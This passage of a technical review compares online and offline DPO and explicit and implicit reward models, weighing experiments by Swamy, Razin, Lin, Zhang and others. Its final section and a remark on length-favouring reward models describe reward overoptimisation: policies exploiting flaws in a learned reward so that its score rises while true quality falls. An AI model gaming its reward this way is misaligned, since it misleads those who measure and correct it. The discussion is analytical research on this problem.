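For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post at a temperature of 0.1, about 2.3 million in all, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each post. Temperature divides the logits before sampling, so a token that is twice as likely as another at a temperature of 1 becomes 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely at 0.1. The 25 summaries therefore stay fairly close to the policy's most likely wording. One pass of DPO took about 726 training steps in either route.

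For each of 600 test posts, GPT-4o compared the model's summary with one written by a person and chose the better one. The table gives the share of comparisons that the model won, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
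| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

After one pass from the supervised model, online DPO outperforms offline DPO by 6.4 points with the smaller model and 5.9 with the larger. After two passes, the smaller model does 7.1 points better if the second pass is online rather than offline. There is no two-pass offline run for the larger model, and starting from the offline policy did not improve its online DPO result. These comparisons match the number of training steps but not the total computation, because online DPO also requires training the reward model and generating the summaries.

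A win rate near 50% on 600 posts has a standard error of about two points, and averaging over three runs reduces it somewhat. Gaps of six or seven points are therefore hard to attribute to chance, but gaps of one or two points are weak evidence of a real difference.

The gap is also unlikely to come from careless tuning of offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning it, obtained much higher scores than earlier work had reported, and then used the same settings for online DPO.

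In the preprint, they checked whether online DPO had only learned to write summaries that GPT-4o rates highly. They scored the policies on the objective that both routes are meant to optimise, which combines fit to the preference data with closeness to the reference policy (the KL term). A round of online DPO improved the offline policy on this measure too. This makes it less likely that the gains are an artefact of the judge, but it doesn't show that the online policy fits people's preferences better, because the improvement could come from the KL term, which offline DPO controls poorly.

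### The value of online samples

Swamy and colleagues object that Tang and colleagues' conclusion lacks a mechanism, because by the data-processing inequality the labels on the new samples add no human judgement. Writing text, unlike a robot's movements, also brings in no observations from an outside environment.

This is an argument, not an experiment, and it rules out only new information. The choice of samples still determines which mistakes the policy trains on. For example, if a policy often invents details, its own summaries will contain invented details that the reward model can penalise, whereas the original pairs may contain few.

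### Regularisation towards the reference policy

On the coverage account, offline DPO does worse because it can't control how far the policy moves on responses outside the data. Swamy and colleagues call this "certainly a contributing factor" but give four reasons to think that it isn't the whole explanation:

- Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples, as Song and colleagues did, leaves part of the gap.
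- SimPO, a direct method without a reference policy, does well on several benchmarks.
- Online methods also win on some tasks where staying close to the reference policy matters little.
- Their own online and offline runs used the same regulariser, and the gap remained.

The first reason is the strongest because it comes from an experiment that changed the regularisation directly. SimPO's success shows that a method can do well without a reference policy, but better control of the policy might still improve it. The last reason is weak because Song and colleagues' theory concerns exactly this case, in which the same DPO loss restrains a policy on the responses in its training data but may not do so elsewhere.

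The regularisation may not have been equally strong in the two routes, although β is 0.05 in both. The appendix states that the online runs computed the DPO loss with logits scaled for a temperature of 0.1, and it mentions no such scaling for offline DPO. With that scaling, raising one token's logit by 0.1 relative to another changes their log odds by 1 instead of 0.1. The online policy can then reach a given margin between winner and loser with much smaller changes to its logits.

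### Easier optimisation

Another possibility is that offline training faces a harder optimisation problem, with more poor solutions in which it can get stuck. Swamy and colleagues attribute this view to Xu and colleagues, and reply that Xu and colleagues' experiments compared offline DPO with PPO. In Swamy and colleagues' own experiments, online and offline training minimise the same loss over the same number of pairs, and they see no reason why online pairs should make the loss easier to minimise.

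They also test a more careful version of the idea, that redundant data can reduce the computation needed to find a solution, just as extra numbers make a sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the answer. They added the posts from supervised fine-tuning to online DPO, with summaries from the policy and labels from the reward model, which by their count nearly tripled the training data. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% in the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% in the larger, well within the noise.

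This is good evidence that another hundred thousand redundant pairs do not help. It is weaker evidence about the first 92,900, because the benefit of redundant data could have levelled off by then.

The experiment also doesn't rule out other reasons why online pairs might be easier to learn from. People disagree about which of two summaries is better, so the original labels contain contradictions, whereas a reward model applies one rule throughout. The best and worst of 25 summaries may also differ more clearly than the two in a typical human comparison. Fisch and colleagues' distillation result on unbiased data makes cleaner labels alone an unlikely explanation, but that experiment didn't test the effect of choosing pairs that differ more clearly.

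### More varied data for the reward model

The best publicly available reward models are trained on more varied data than most DPO policies. Perhaps explicit reward models are better at using varied data. The human comparisons in these experiments are also varied, since they involve summaries from many policies.

Swamy and colleagues therefore built a narrower dataset. The supervised model wrote two summaries of each post, and GPT-4o chose the better one. If reward models owed their advantage to variety, that advantage should shrink on this dataset.

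| Training, 1.4 billion parameters | Human labels, summaries from many policies | GPT-4o labels, summaries from the supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 56.8% |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 65.2% |

Swamy and colleagues emphasise the last row. Online DPO still improves the offline policy by 8.4 points on the narrow dataset, compared with 9.6 on the human data, so varied data can't be the main reason for the improvement. No offline run made two passes over the narrow dataset, but a second pass added only 2.5 points on the human data, so extra training probably explains only a small part of the 8.4.

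In the first two rows, however, the advantage of online DPO falls from 6.4 points to 2.0 with equal training from the supervised model. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because online DPO here amounts to relabelling summaries from the same policy. But the proper-learning hypothesis does not explain why the gap shrinks, because summaries are as hard to write and as easy to judge as before. The result fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training improves when its data resemble the starting policy's output. This evidence is only suggestive, since both gaps are uncertain by a couple of points and the same model now provides the labels and judges the results.

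Together, the rows suggest that a reward model is most useful once the policy has changed. The original comparisons then no longer match the policy's outputs, and the reward model can supply new comparisons.

### Better generalisation

A reward model can label the policy's new summaries only if it generalises to them. Swamy and colleagues compared an explicit reward model with two implicit ones, DPO's reward model and the version of it without a reference policy. All three were trained from the same supervised model on the same pairs. The table gives the likelihood each model assigned to human choices in held-out pairs, where guessing would give 0.5.

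| Reward model | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Implicit, without a reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Implicit, DPO | 0.526 | 0.545 |

The explicit model does best at both sizes, but these figures depend on confidence as well as ranking. A model that ranked every pair correctly, always with a reward difference of 0.1, would score only 0.525. DPO multiplies its log-ratios by 0.05, so its reward differences could easily be that small.

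Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because only the ranking matters. Swamy and colleagues used each reward model to choose among up to 25 summaries from either the supervised model or the offline DPO policy. For large enough N, the reward models ranked in the same order as in the table. Choosing among the DPO policy's samples with its own implicit reward improved its output, but choosing with the explicit reward model improved it significantly more.

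The explicit reward model was also trained differently from the implicit ones, with ten times the learning rate and half the batch size, so it took twice as many steps. Swamy and colleagues chose the lower rate for the implicit models because DPO performed much better with it, but the rate that produces the best policy may not produce the best scorer. The experiment therefore shows that the explicit reward model in this pipeline was the better scorer, but not how much of the difference came from its scalar head.

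The finding does not conflict with Tang and colleagues' result that better classifiers wrote worse responses. Tang and colleagues tested whether a policy that classifies well also writes well, while Swamy and colleagues tested whether a model that classifies well is good at choosing among responses that a policy has already written.

Swamy and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete, because two models with the same starting point and data have no obvious reason to generalise differently. They propose that a verifier is simpler to learn than a generator.

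### Reward-model size

To test whether summaries are easier to judge than to write, Swamy and colleagues used explicit reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to choose among summaries from supervised policies with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. A reward model much smaller than the policy gave almost the same win rate as one of equal size, and a much larger one did not clearly improve it. A larger policy did improve the win rate. They infer that the verifier can be a smaller network than the generator.

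The experiment shows that a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters is large enough for this dataset. But noisy labels or too few preference pairs could also prevent larger reward models from doing better, even if the true reward were complicated. The benefit of a larger policy comes at least partly from pre-training, since the larger supervised model writes better summaries before preference training. A fairer comparison would measure how large a network must be to learn the change that preference training makes to the policy.

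Swamy and colleagues point out that the hypothesis is consistent with the results on rival explanations, because none of those experiments made writing summaries easier relative to judging them. This is limited evidence, since any lasting advantage of explicit reward models as scorers would produce much the same pattern. The hypothesis makes a more distinctive prediction for tasks where writing is no harder than judging.

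### Two-word summaries

Swamy and colleagues first made the writing task easier by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53. This is close to the case of a single-token response, where a policy could compute its probabilities directly from the rewards of the possible tokens, with no later tokens to plan for. Nobody had collected human preferences for such short summaries, so GPT-4o wrote the pairs of summaries, chose the preferred one in each, supplied the reference summaries and judged the results on 6,000 posts.

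The supervised model won 6.3% of comparisons, offline DPO won 21.9%, and online DPO starting from the offline policy won 23.2%. Online training added 1.3 percentage points, compared with 9.6 on full summaries with the same model size.

A low win rate can hide real improvements, because the same increase in quality moves a win rate less at 22% than at 50%. On the log-odds scale, which allows for this, online DPO gained 0.39 on full summaries and 0.07 on two-word summaries, still only about a fifth as much. GPT-4o's labels don't explain the difference either, because online DPO gained 8.4 points on full summaries when it used them.

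There may still have been less room for improvement. The reference summaries came from GPT-4o, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters might be unable to match them much more often, however well it was trained. Online DPO also needs variety among its 25 samples. At a temperature of 0.1, many of the two-word summaries could be identical. If the most likely summary had a probability of 99%, all 25 would be the same for 78% of posts. The best and worst samples would then often be the same text, and the policy would learn nothing from comparing them.

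The coverage account makes the same prediction as the proper-learning hypothesis. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed number of comparisons covers a larger share of what the policy might write. The result matches Swamy and colleagues' prediction, but shortening the summaries changes too many things at once to show that removing the gap between writing and judging caused it.

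### ROUGE-L as the reward

In the other test, Swamy and colleagues made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. Suppose the reference is "man lost keys at work" and the model writes "man lost his keys". The two share three words in order, and the score is twice that number divided by the total number of words in both, or 6/9 = 0.67.

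Neither the policy nor the reward model receives the reference as input. To score a summary exactly, a reward model would need to encode the reference for every post. Copying that reference would then give the best summary, so judging summaries would be as hard as writing them.

The supervised model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones with the highest and lowest ROUGE-L scores became the preference pair. Offline DPO reached 0.354 on held-out posts. A round of online DPO from that policy reached 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358.

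The second pass suggests that offline DPO had not reached its limit, so a lack of room for improvement is an unlikely explanation. A gain of 0.004 is tiny, however, and without the supervised model's score, the comparison doesn't show how much preference training had improved ROUGE-L.

The more serious problem is that the reward model may have learned almost nothing. For a new post, it can at best estimate how much a summary will overlap with one that a person might write. If it ranked summaries almost at random, online DPO would have no useful labels, and the result would look the same. Every explanation of the usual gap predicts that online training fails with a useless reward model, so the result would provide little evidence about proper learning. To distinguish these cases, one could compare explicit and implicit reward models in best-of-N sampling with ROUGE-L. The hypothesis predicts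 that both would do better than chance and about equally well.

Offline DPO also had better data in this test than in the main experiment. Its pairs were the best and worst of 25 samples from the starting policy, with exact labels, much like the pairs that online DPO normally trains on. This probably narrowed the usual gap between offline and online DPO without closing it, since online DPO still brought a large gain in the GPT-4o experiment, where the offline pairs also came from the starting policy.

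Both results support the hypothesis, because they match a prediction that could have failed. A more decisive test would vary only how hard good responses are to write, while keeping the length and source of the responses and the accuracy of the reward model the same.

### The gap across dataset sizes

If online DPO does better because it needs fewer examples, the gap should eventually close as the dataset grows. In the preprint, Swamy and colleagues trained both methods on different fractions of the preference pairs and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They suggest that learning to write summaries directly would take far more pairs than the full dataset contains.

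This gap is larger than those in the main results. The experiment started online DPO from the supervised model. In the conference version, the same comparison on the full dataset gives gaps of 6.4 points at 1.4 billion parameters and 5.9 at 2.8 billion. The 9.6-point gain is closer, but it comes from starting online DPO from the offline policy, which involves twice as much training. The preprint's text does not give the model size for the experiment on dataset size, so a different model might explain the discrepancy. The conference version omits the experiment. The smaller figures are therefore the better estimate of the advantage at equal training.

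A gap that stays constant as the dataset grows is weak evidence for an advantage in sample complexity. It is consistent with the hypothesis if the learned reward models become more complicated as the data grow, but a gap caused by better training samples, or by policies that the network can't represent, could be constant too. A gap that narrowed on a much larger dataset would support the hypothesis more clearly.

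### Stale and fresh samples

Swamy and colleagues sampled only once per round of online DPO, so their "online" training is close to what Lanchantin and colleagues call offline, in which a verifier labels responses from the starting model. Lanchantin and colleagues' results show how much it helps to update the model that generates the responses.

All their runs began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against a known solution. For general instructions, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. They also tried GRPO, an online reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Math500 in the table is a set of mathematics problems. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 are automated comparisons of responses, judged here by GPT-4o and GPT-4 respectively.

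| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps was enough to reach 58.9, so training does not have to be fully online to get the benefit. On general instructions, the same interval made training unstable. Some of the improvement there could also come from exploiting the reward model, which tended to favour long responses. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced this risk by selecting checkpoints by length-adjusted reward, and AlpacaEval 2.0 also adjusts for length.

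The mathematics results matter most for the proper-learning hypothesis. Offline and online DPO used the same exact verifier, so neither had to learn one from limited data, yet fresh samples still added five points. This difference comes from the policy's changing output, as Tang and colleagues had argued, not from a simpler verifier. Online samples can therefore have practical value without containing any new human judgement.

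The benefits of a learned verifier and of fresh samples are compatible. On the hypothesis, reinforcement learning should find a policy that is nearly optimal for the verifier, and fresh samples may bring it closer to the optimum. But studies that compare fully online training with DPO on a fixed set of human pairs combine both effects, so their gaps overstate what a learned verifier contributes. Swamy and colleagues' comparison from the supervised model excludes most of the benefit of fresh samples, which may be one reason its gap is only about six points.

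### Longer tasks

Swamy and colleagues predict a wider gap on tasks that need more planning, such as multi-turn conversations, robotics, and agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions to reach a goal. In such tasks it may be easy to see whether the goal was reached, but the policy has to choose well at every step. Their experiments cannot test this prediction, because the longest response was 53 tokens and the largest model they trained had 6.9 billion parameters.

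A wider gap on long tasks would not by itself confirm the hypothesis, because longer responses also make coverage much worse as density ratios multiply from token to token. A useful experiment would compare tasks of equal length that differ in how much planning they need, with the same preference pairs, loss and number of training steps for both routes.

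## Why explicit reward models generalise better

Swamy and colleagues argue that explicit reward models judged new summaries more accurately than implicit ones because a verifier is simpler to learn than a generator. An implicit reward model is also a policy, so on this view it has to learn the harder of the two. Razin and colleagues propose instead that implicit models depend too heavily on the exact words of a response. That would put them at a disadvantage even when a good response is as easy to write as to recognise.

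### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already measured the gap in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward model from three instruction-tuned language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. Each reward model was trained on one of three preference datasets and tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on the held-out pairs and in more than 90% on the other datasets. Across five settings with a shift between training and test data, they report that the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

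One test changed the prompts from forum posts to news articles, and another kept the same prompts but used responses written by Llama 3 models. The explicit model did better in both. The training settings differed, however. The explicit models made one pass through the data, while the implicit ones made two passes at a fifth of the learning rate.

### Verifying without generating

Razin and colleagues tested the idea that implicit models suffer because they must learn to generate. They began with a theorem about tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect. A reward model verifies such a task with margin δ if it scores every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one. The proof builds a policy from the reference policy:

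π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(δ/β) / Z(x) if y is correct

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / Z(x) if y is incorrect

The implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), is then exactly δ higher for correct responses. Because Z(x) is greater than 1, the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of less than exp(δ/β). If the reference policy writes a correct response once in a billion attempts and δ = β, the new policy does so fewer than three times in a billion, even though its implicit reward ranks every correct response above every incorrect one.

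If every correct response gains at least a factor of exp(δ/β) relative to every incorrect one, the odds of a correct answer grow by at least that factor. With β = 0.05 and a margin δ of 1, the factor is e²⁰, or about 490 million, and the new policy would answer correctly about a third of the time, which is the worst any policy with that margin could do. Separating all correct responses from all incorrect ones by a wide margin therefore requires better generation, but ranking accuracy doesn't, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

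The policy in the proof is also soft-optimal for a reward of δ for correct responses and 0 for the rest. Its exact token probabilities can be as hard to compute as counting the solutions of a formula, so the theorem doesn't show that a network could learn it. But a much simpler policy can also rank responses correctly. Suppose the reference policy draws the end marker half the time after any complete answer. A new policy copies the reference at every token, except that it draws the end marker 90% of the time after a correct answer. Every correct response then gains β ln 1.8 in score, and no incorrect response gains (if text that runs on past a correct answer counts as incorrect). This policy only has to check the finished answer, as an explicit reward model does, and its chance of writing a correct response less than doubles.

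Razin and colleagues' experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes around a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle only requires confirming that each step follows an edge, but unless P = NP there is no fast general method for finding a cycle. The training set had 1,000 graphs with ten vertices, each paired with one ordering of the vertices that forms a cycle and one that doesn't. Both reward models started from Pythia-1B.

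On 200 new graphs, the explicit model chose the right ordering 98.0% of the time and the implicit model 99.3%. In each of three runs, the implicit model failed to write a cycle for any of the 1,200 training and test graphs.

Those failures don't show that training left the policy's ability to generate Hamiltonian cycles unchanged. Given how the graphs were built, each has about 11 such cycles on average, so a random ordering of the vertices forms one about once in 16,000 attempts. A policy three times as good as random guessing would still have an even chance of producing none in 3,600 attempts. But a policy with a success rate of 0.1% would very probably have produced at least one, so the trained policy's rate was probably no higher than that. It still ranked over 99% of new pairs correctly, which refutes the claim that an implicit model has to generate well in order to rank well.

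### How one training step changes each score

To find another cause, Razin and colleagues worked out how a small training step on one preference pair changes the score of a different response. They simplified the problem by holding the network's hidden representations fixed, so that only the final layer learns. For an explicit model, the score of a new response ȳ to a prompt x̄ changes by

η · g · ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)⟩

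where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The score rises if the new response's representation is closer to the winner's than to the loser's. The words of the responses matter only through these representations, which tend to reflect meaning.

Suppose the winner is "yes", with representation (1, 0), and the loser is "no", with (−1, 0). If "certainly" has representation (0.8, 0.6) and "nope" has (−0.8, 0.6), the step raises the score of "certainly" by 1.6ηg and lowers that of "nope" by the same amount, even though the model never trained on either word.

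An implicit model's score is a sum over tokens, so its change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two preceding contexts by a coefficient:

ρ = [1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − p₁ − p₂ + overlap

Here p₁ is the probability of the new response's token in the training context, and p₂ is the probability of the training token in the new context. The overlap is the product of a token's probabilities in the two contexts, summed over the vocabulary. Terms for the winner are added and terms for the loser are subtracted.

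If two contexts both give "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 0.4 each and spread the rest over many rare tokens, the overlap is about 0.32. For two occurrences of "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.8 + 0.32 = 0.52. For "yes" in one context and "certainly" in the other, ρ is −0.8 + 0.32 = −0.48. Raising the score of "yes" therefore tends to lower the score of "certainly", because the two words are interchangeable there and compete for the same probability. Similarly, lowering the score of "no" can raise the score of "nope".

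### A theorem about unseen words

Razin and colleagues turned this difference into a theorem for a simplified case. Its assumptions are that:

- the hidden representations stay fixed
- every training response is a single token
- both models are able to rank all the training pairs correctly
- the learning rate is below a stated limit
- the test responses are single tokens that never occur as training responses.

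Under these assumptions, gradient descent brings the training loss of both models to zero, but the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50% throughout training. Each token has its own row of weights in the final layer, and preference training never updates the rows of unseen tokens. The difference between two unseen tokens' scores therefore doesn't change. All the test pairs remain tied, and a tie counts as half correct.

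One linear rule on the hidden representations separates preferred from rejected responses in the training data by the widest margin. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that this rule ranks correctly. This guarantee depends on the quality of the representations. If they put "certainly" close to "no", the explicit model could do worse than chance.

Fixing the representations matters more for the implicit model's result. In ordinary training the whole network changes, so the scores of unseen words can change too, possibly in the right direction. Single-token responses are also an extreme case, since two long responses nearly always share some tokens. Razin and colleagues mention a result by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same, so the problem in the theorem comes from new wording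 in the responses rather than from new prompts.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues trained the full networks in a small experiment. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. In each training pair, the preferred reply was one of four handwritten agreements and the rejected reply was one of four disagreements. Across four starting models, both kinds of reward model reached 100% accuracy on the original wording, including on new prompts. On reworded replies, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit models fell to about 2%.

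An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, and the wording may partly explain why. Both reworded agreements begin with "My", as in "My response would be certainly". Half of the original disagreements also begin with "My", as in "My judgement: no", but none of the original agreements do. Training would therefore have lowered the probability of "My" as a first word, which would have lowered the score of every reworded agreement. This is the kind of surface cue that the theory describes, but the accuracy might have been nearer 50% with other paraphrases.

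The larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models was trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat responses or translated them into French or Spanish to change their wording but not their meaning. In a manual check of 40 paraphrases, one had changed the meaning.

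| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better on reworded chat, but rewording lowered their scores by 8.7 points and the implicit models' scores by only 4.4. Most of the gap was already there on ordinary chat pairs. Razin and colleagues reply that new pairs from the same dataset express familiar kinds of content in different words, so these pairs also test sensitivity to wording. That is plausible, but Lin and colleagues found hardly any gap on held-out pairs, including with UltraFeedback. The small training sample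 might explain the difference if implicit models need more examples to catch up.

The clearest evidence for surface cues is the change of mathematics dataset, where the implicit models fell from 97.2% to near chance and the explicit models lost no accuracy. The second dataset is not a reworded version of the first, so more than the wording may have changed. The result for chat-trained models on mathematics and code is harder to reconcile with either explanation. The implicit models won by almost ten points, although a correct proof or program is often much harder to write than to check. Razin and colleagues do not explain why this happens, but conclude that other factors must also affect how reward models generalise.

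Two other differences between explicit and implicit reward models were also tested. The first is that an explicit model normally uses only the representation at the end of the response, whereas an implicit one uses the representation before every token. Training explicit models on all the intermediate representations did not remove the gap in generalisation. The second is that the implicit score includes a reference policy, and dropping it did not remove the gap either.

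A third kind of reward model receives the prompt and response followed by a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability of "Yes". Like an implicit model, it keeps the language model's ordinary output layer, but its results resembled those of the explicit models, including perfect accuracy on the reworded agreements. The implicit models' weakness therefore seems to come from scoring a response by the probability of its own tokens, not from the lack of a scalar head.

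### Random labels and the size of the class

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward model on responses generated by the policy, which are the kind scored in online training. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human preferences on a dialogue dataset, and the models compared were from the Pythia family. The policy generated between 2 and 16 responses to each prompt, and each reward model was used to pick the best and worst. The explicit model was more accurate for every number of responses. Its predicted preference probabilities were also closer to the true ones on held-out pairs. The main text says the learning rate and batch size were the same throughout, but the appendix lists ten times the learning rate and twice the batch size for the explicit model.

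Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the class each model searches, much as the proper-learning hypothesis does for policies. For a finite class F that contains the true preference function, they prove that the error after n pairs is at most 2 ln(|F|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The error is the average squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They argue that implicit reward models search a richer class. In Pythia-1.4B, the output layer has about 103 million weights, compared with about 2,000 in a scalar head.

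This count proves little by itself, because both models also train the rest of the network, which has over a billion weights, and many settings of the output layer may rank responses in the same way.

Their experiment with random labels is more informative. It replaced the label on every training pair with a coin flip, so the labels had no pattern to learn. After three passes, the implicit model's training loss was close to zero, while the explicit model's had stayed near that of random guessing. The implicit model's loss on real validation labels rose because it had memorised the random ones.

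The explicit model might also have memorised the labels with longer training or a higher learning rate. An implicit score adds up changes over hundreds of tokens, so the same small update may move it much further than it moves an explicit score. The experiment therefore measures how readily each model fits noise under one training recipe, not how many functions its class contains. That is arguably the more useful quantity for the proper-learning hypothesis, which relies on what training selects from a very large class. A bias towards simple rewards would make the explicit model more resistant to noise than the implicit one, but so would a tendency in implicit models to memorise particular strings of words. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

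### What the proper-learning hypothesis needs

Razin and colleagues limit their conclusion to ranking accuracy. They accept that a gap between generation and verification may help explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, and suggest that surface cues could be another cause.

The hypothesis about policies requires only that learning a good verifier from people's choices takes fewer examples than learning a good policy from them, so it does not depend on the refuted claim. The Hamiltonian experiment fits this well, since 1,000 preference pairs were enough to learn to recognise a cycle but far too few to learn to write one.

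Swamy and colleagues also use the hypothesis to explain why explicit models are better at scoring responses. This explanation requires a further claim, that an implicit model needs more examples to rank responses equally well. The Hamiltonian results show no sign of this, but both models scored close to 100%, and the difference between their scores amounts to fewer than three of the 200 test graphs. Training on 50 or 100 graphs instead of 1,000 could reveal a difference in sample complexity that this experiment would miss.

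The end-marker example casts doubt on the further claim, because it shows that some policies can rank responses while computing nothing harder than a verifier does. But training may not find such a policy. A DPO step changes the probabilities of all the tokens in both responses, so it is likely to spread the score over the wording instead of concentrating it in a final check. An implicit model could then need more examples even though a simple solution exists, because of how it computes its score, not because generation is hard. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* proves that explicit models have an advantage in sample complexity, but Razin and colleagues object that the result relies on an unusual form of reward model and a fitting method tailored to the true reward.

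Surface cues alone don't easily account for Swamy and colleagues' result on two-word summaries. The theorem about unseen words applies to the shortest responses, so implicit reward models should be weakest on these summaries, yet online DPO gained almost nothing over offline DPO. The theorem would matter less if most of the test summaries reused words from the training pairs. Comparing the two kinds of reward model directly on two-word summaries would help settle this.

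One can estimate the effect of better scoring on policy quality by running the same online procedure twice, with an explicit model labelling the new responses in one run and an implicit model in the other. Lin and colleagues did this with a 2-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval, and Zhang and colleagues did it with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and their simulated human judge.

| Win rate | Offline DPO | Online, implicit labels | Online, explicit labels |
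|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, two rounds | 10.1% | 11.1% | 13.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, three rounds | 63.3% | 66.8% | 72.7% |

When labels came from the implicit reward model instead of the explicit one, online training kept 28% of its gain over offline DPO in one study and 37% in the other. The explicit model's better scoring therefore accounts for most of the improvement in both studies.

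An explicit reward model can also help without any new responses. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on the original pairs, using a mixture of the recorded choices and the explicit model's probabilities as targets. If the explicit model gives the winner a 70% chance, an equal mixture sets the target at 85% instead of 100%. This method, DP3O, reached 68.0%, achieving about half of the online gain. Fisch and colleagues' distillation method, which matches reward differences instead of probabilities, reached only 64.6% in the same comparison. DP3O produced a worse policy when an implicit model supplied the probabilities.

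## When the learned verifier is wrong

Restricting training to policies that are optimal for a simple reward helps only if one of those policies is good and the learned reward leads to it. When the learned reward is wrong, reinforcement learning can make the policy worse.

### Three sources of error

Let V(π) be a policy's true quality, measured by the KL-penalised objective with a reward that reflects what people want. Let π\* be the best policy the network can represent, π° the best policy in the verifier-optimal class Π(R_sim), π_r̂ the soft-optimal policy for the learned reward r̂, and π̂ the policy that training produces. The shortfall of π̂ then splits into three parts:

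V(π\*) − V(π̂) = [V(π\*) − V(π°)] + [V(π°) − V(π_r̂)] + [V(π_r̂) − V(π̂)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which is positive if no simple reward expresses what people want. The second is the estimation error, which comes mainly from fitting the reward to limited data. Even unlimited data may not remove it if R_sim doesn't contain the true reward, since the reward that best fits people's choices may not be the one whose optimal policy is best. The third is the optimisation error, which arises when the policy is not optimal for the learned reward. It can be negative, because when the learned reward is wrong, a policy that only partly optimises it may be better than one that fully optimises it.

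DPO searches all of Π, and every policy is soft-optimal for its own implicit reward. The first and third brackets are therefore zero for DPO, and its whole shortfall is estimation error. The two-step route can reduce the estimation error if the true reward is simple. However, it adds an approximation error if people judge by a complicated rule, and an optimisation error if reinforcement learning doesn't reach the soft-optimal policy for the learned reward. The proper-learning hypothesis holds only if the reduction is larger than the two added errors combined. Fresh samples from the policy can reduce the optimisation error.

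### Reward overoptimisation

In reward overoptimisation, the learned score keeps rising during training while true quality rises and then falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a reward that tracks quality well on typical responses but is highest for a rare bad one.

Suppose the reference policy produces a dull response 60% of the time, a good one 39% and a bad one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the bad response a 2. The table shows how the exact soft-optimal policy for this reward model changes as the KL penalty weakens.

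| β | Probability of the bad response | KL divergence | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 7% | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 2.31 | 1.56 | −0.16 |

Suppose that developers set β to 0.25 and that the true reward counts as simple, so there is no approximation error. The best policy has a value of 0.77 and the optimum for the learned reward has a value of −0.74, so the estimation error is 1.51. If training stops early, at the policy in the row for 0.7, the value is 0.53 and the optimisation error is −1.27, which offsets most of the estimation error.

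Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, from which the team trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each of these and tracked its score from the large "gold" model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas described the change in gold score:

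best-of-N sampling: d · (a − b · d)

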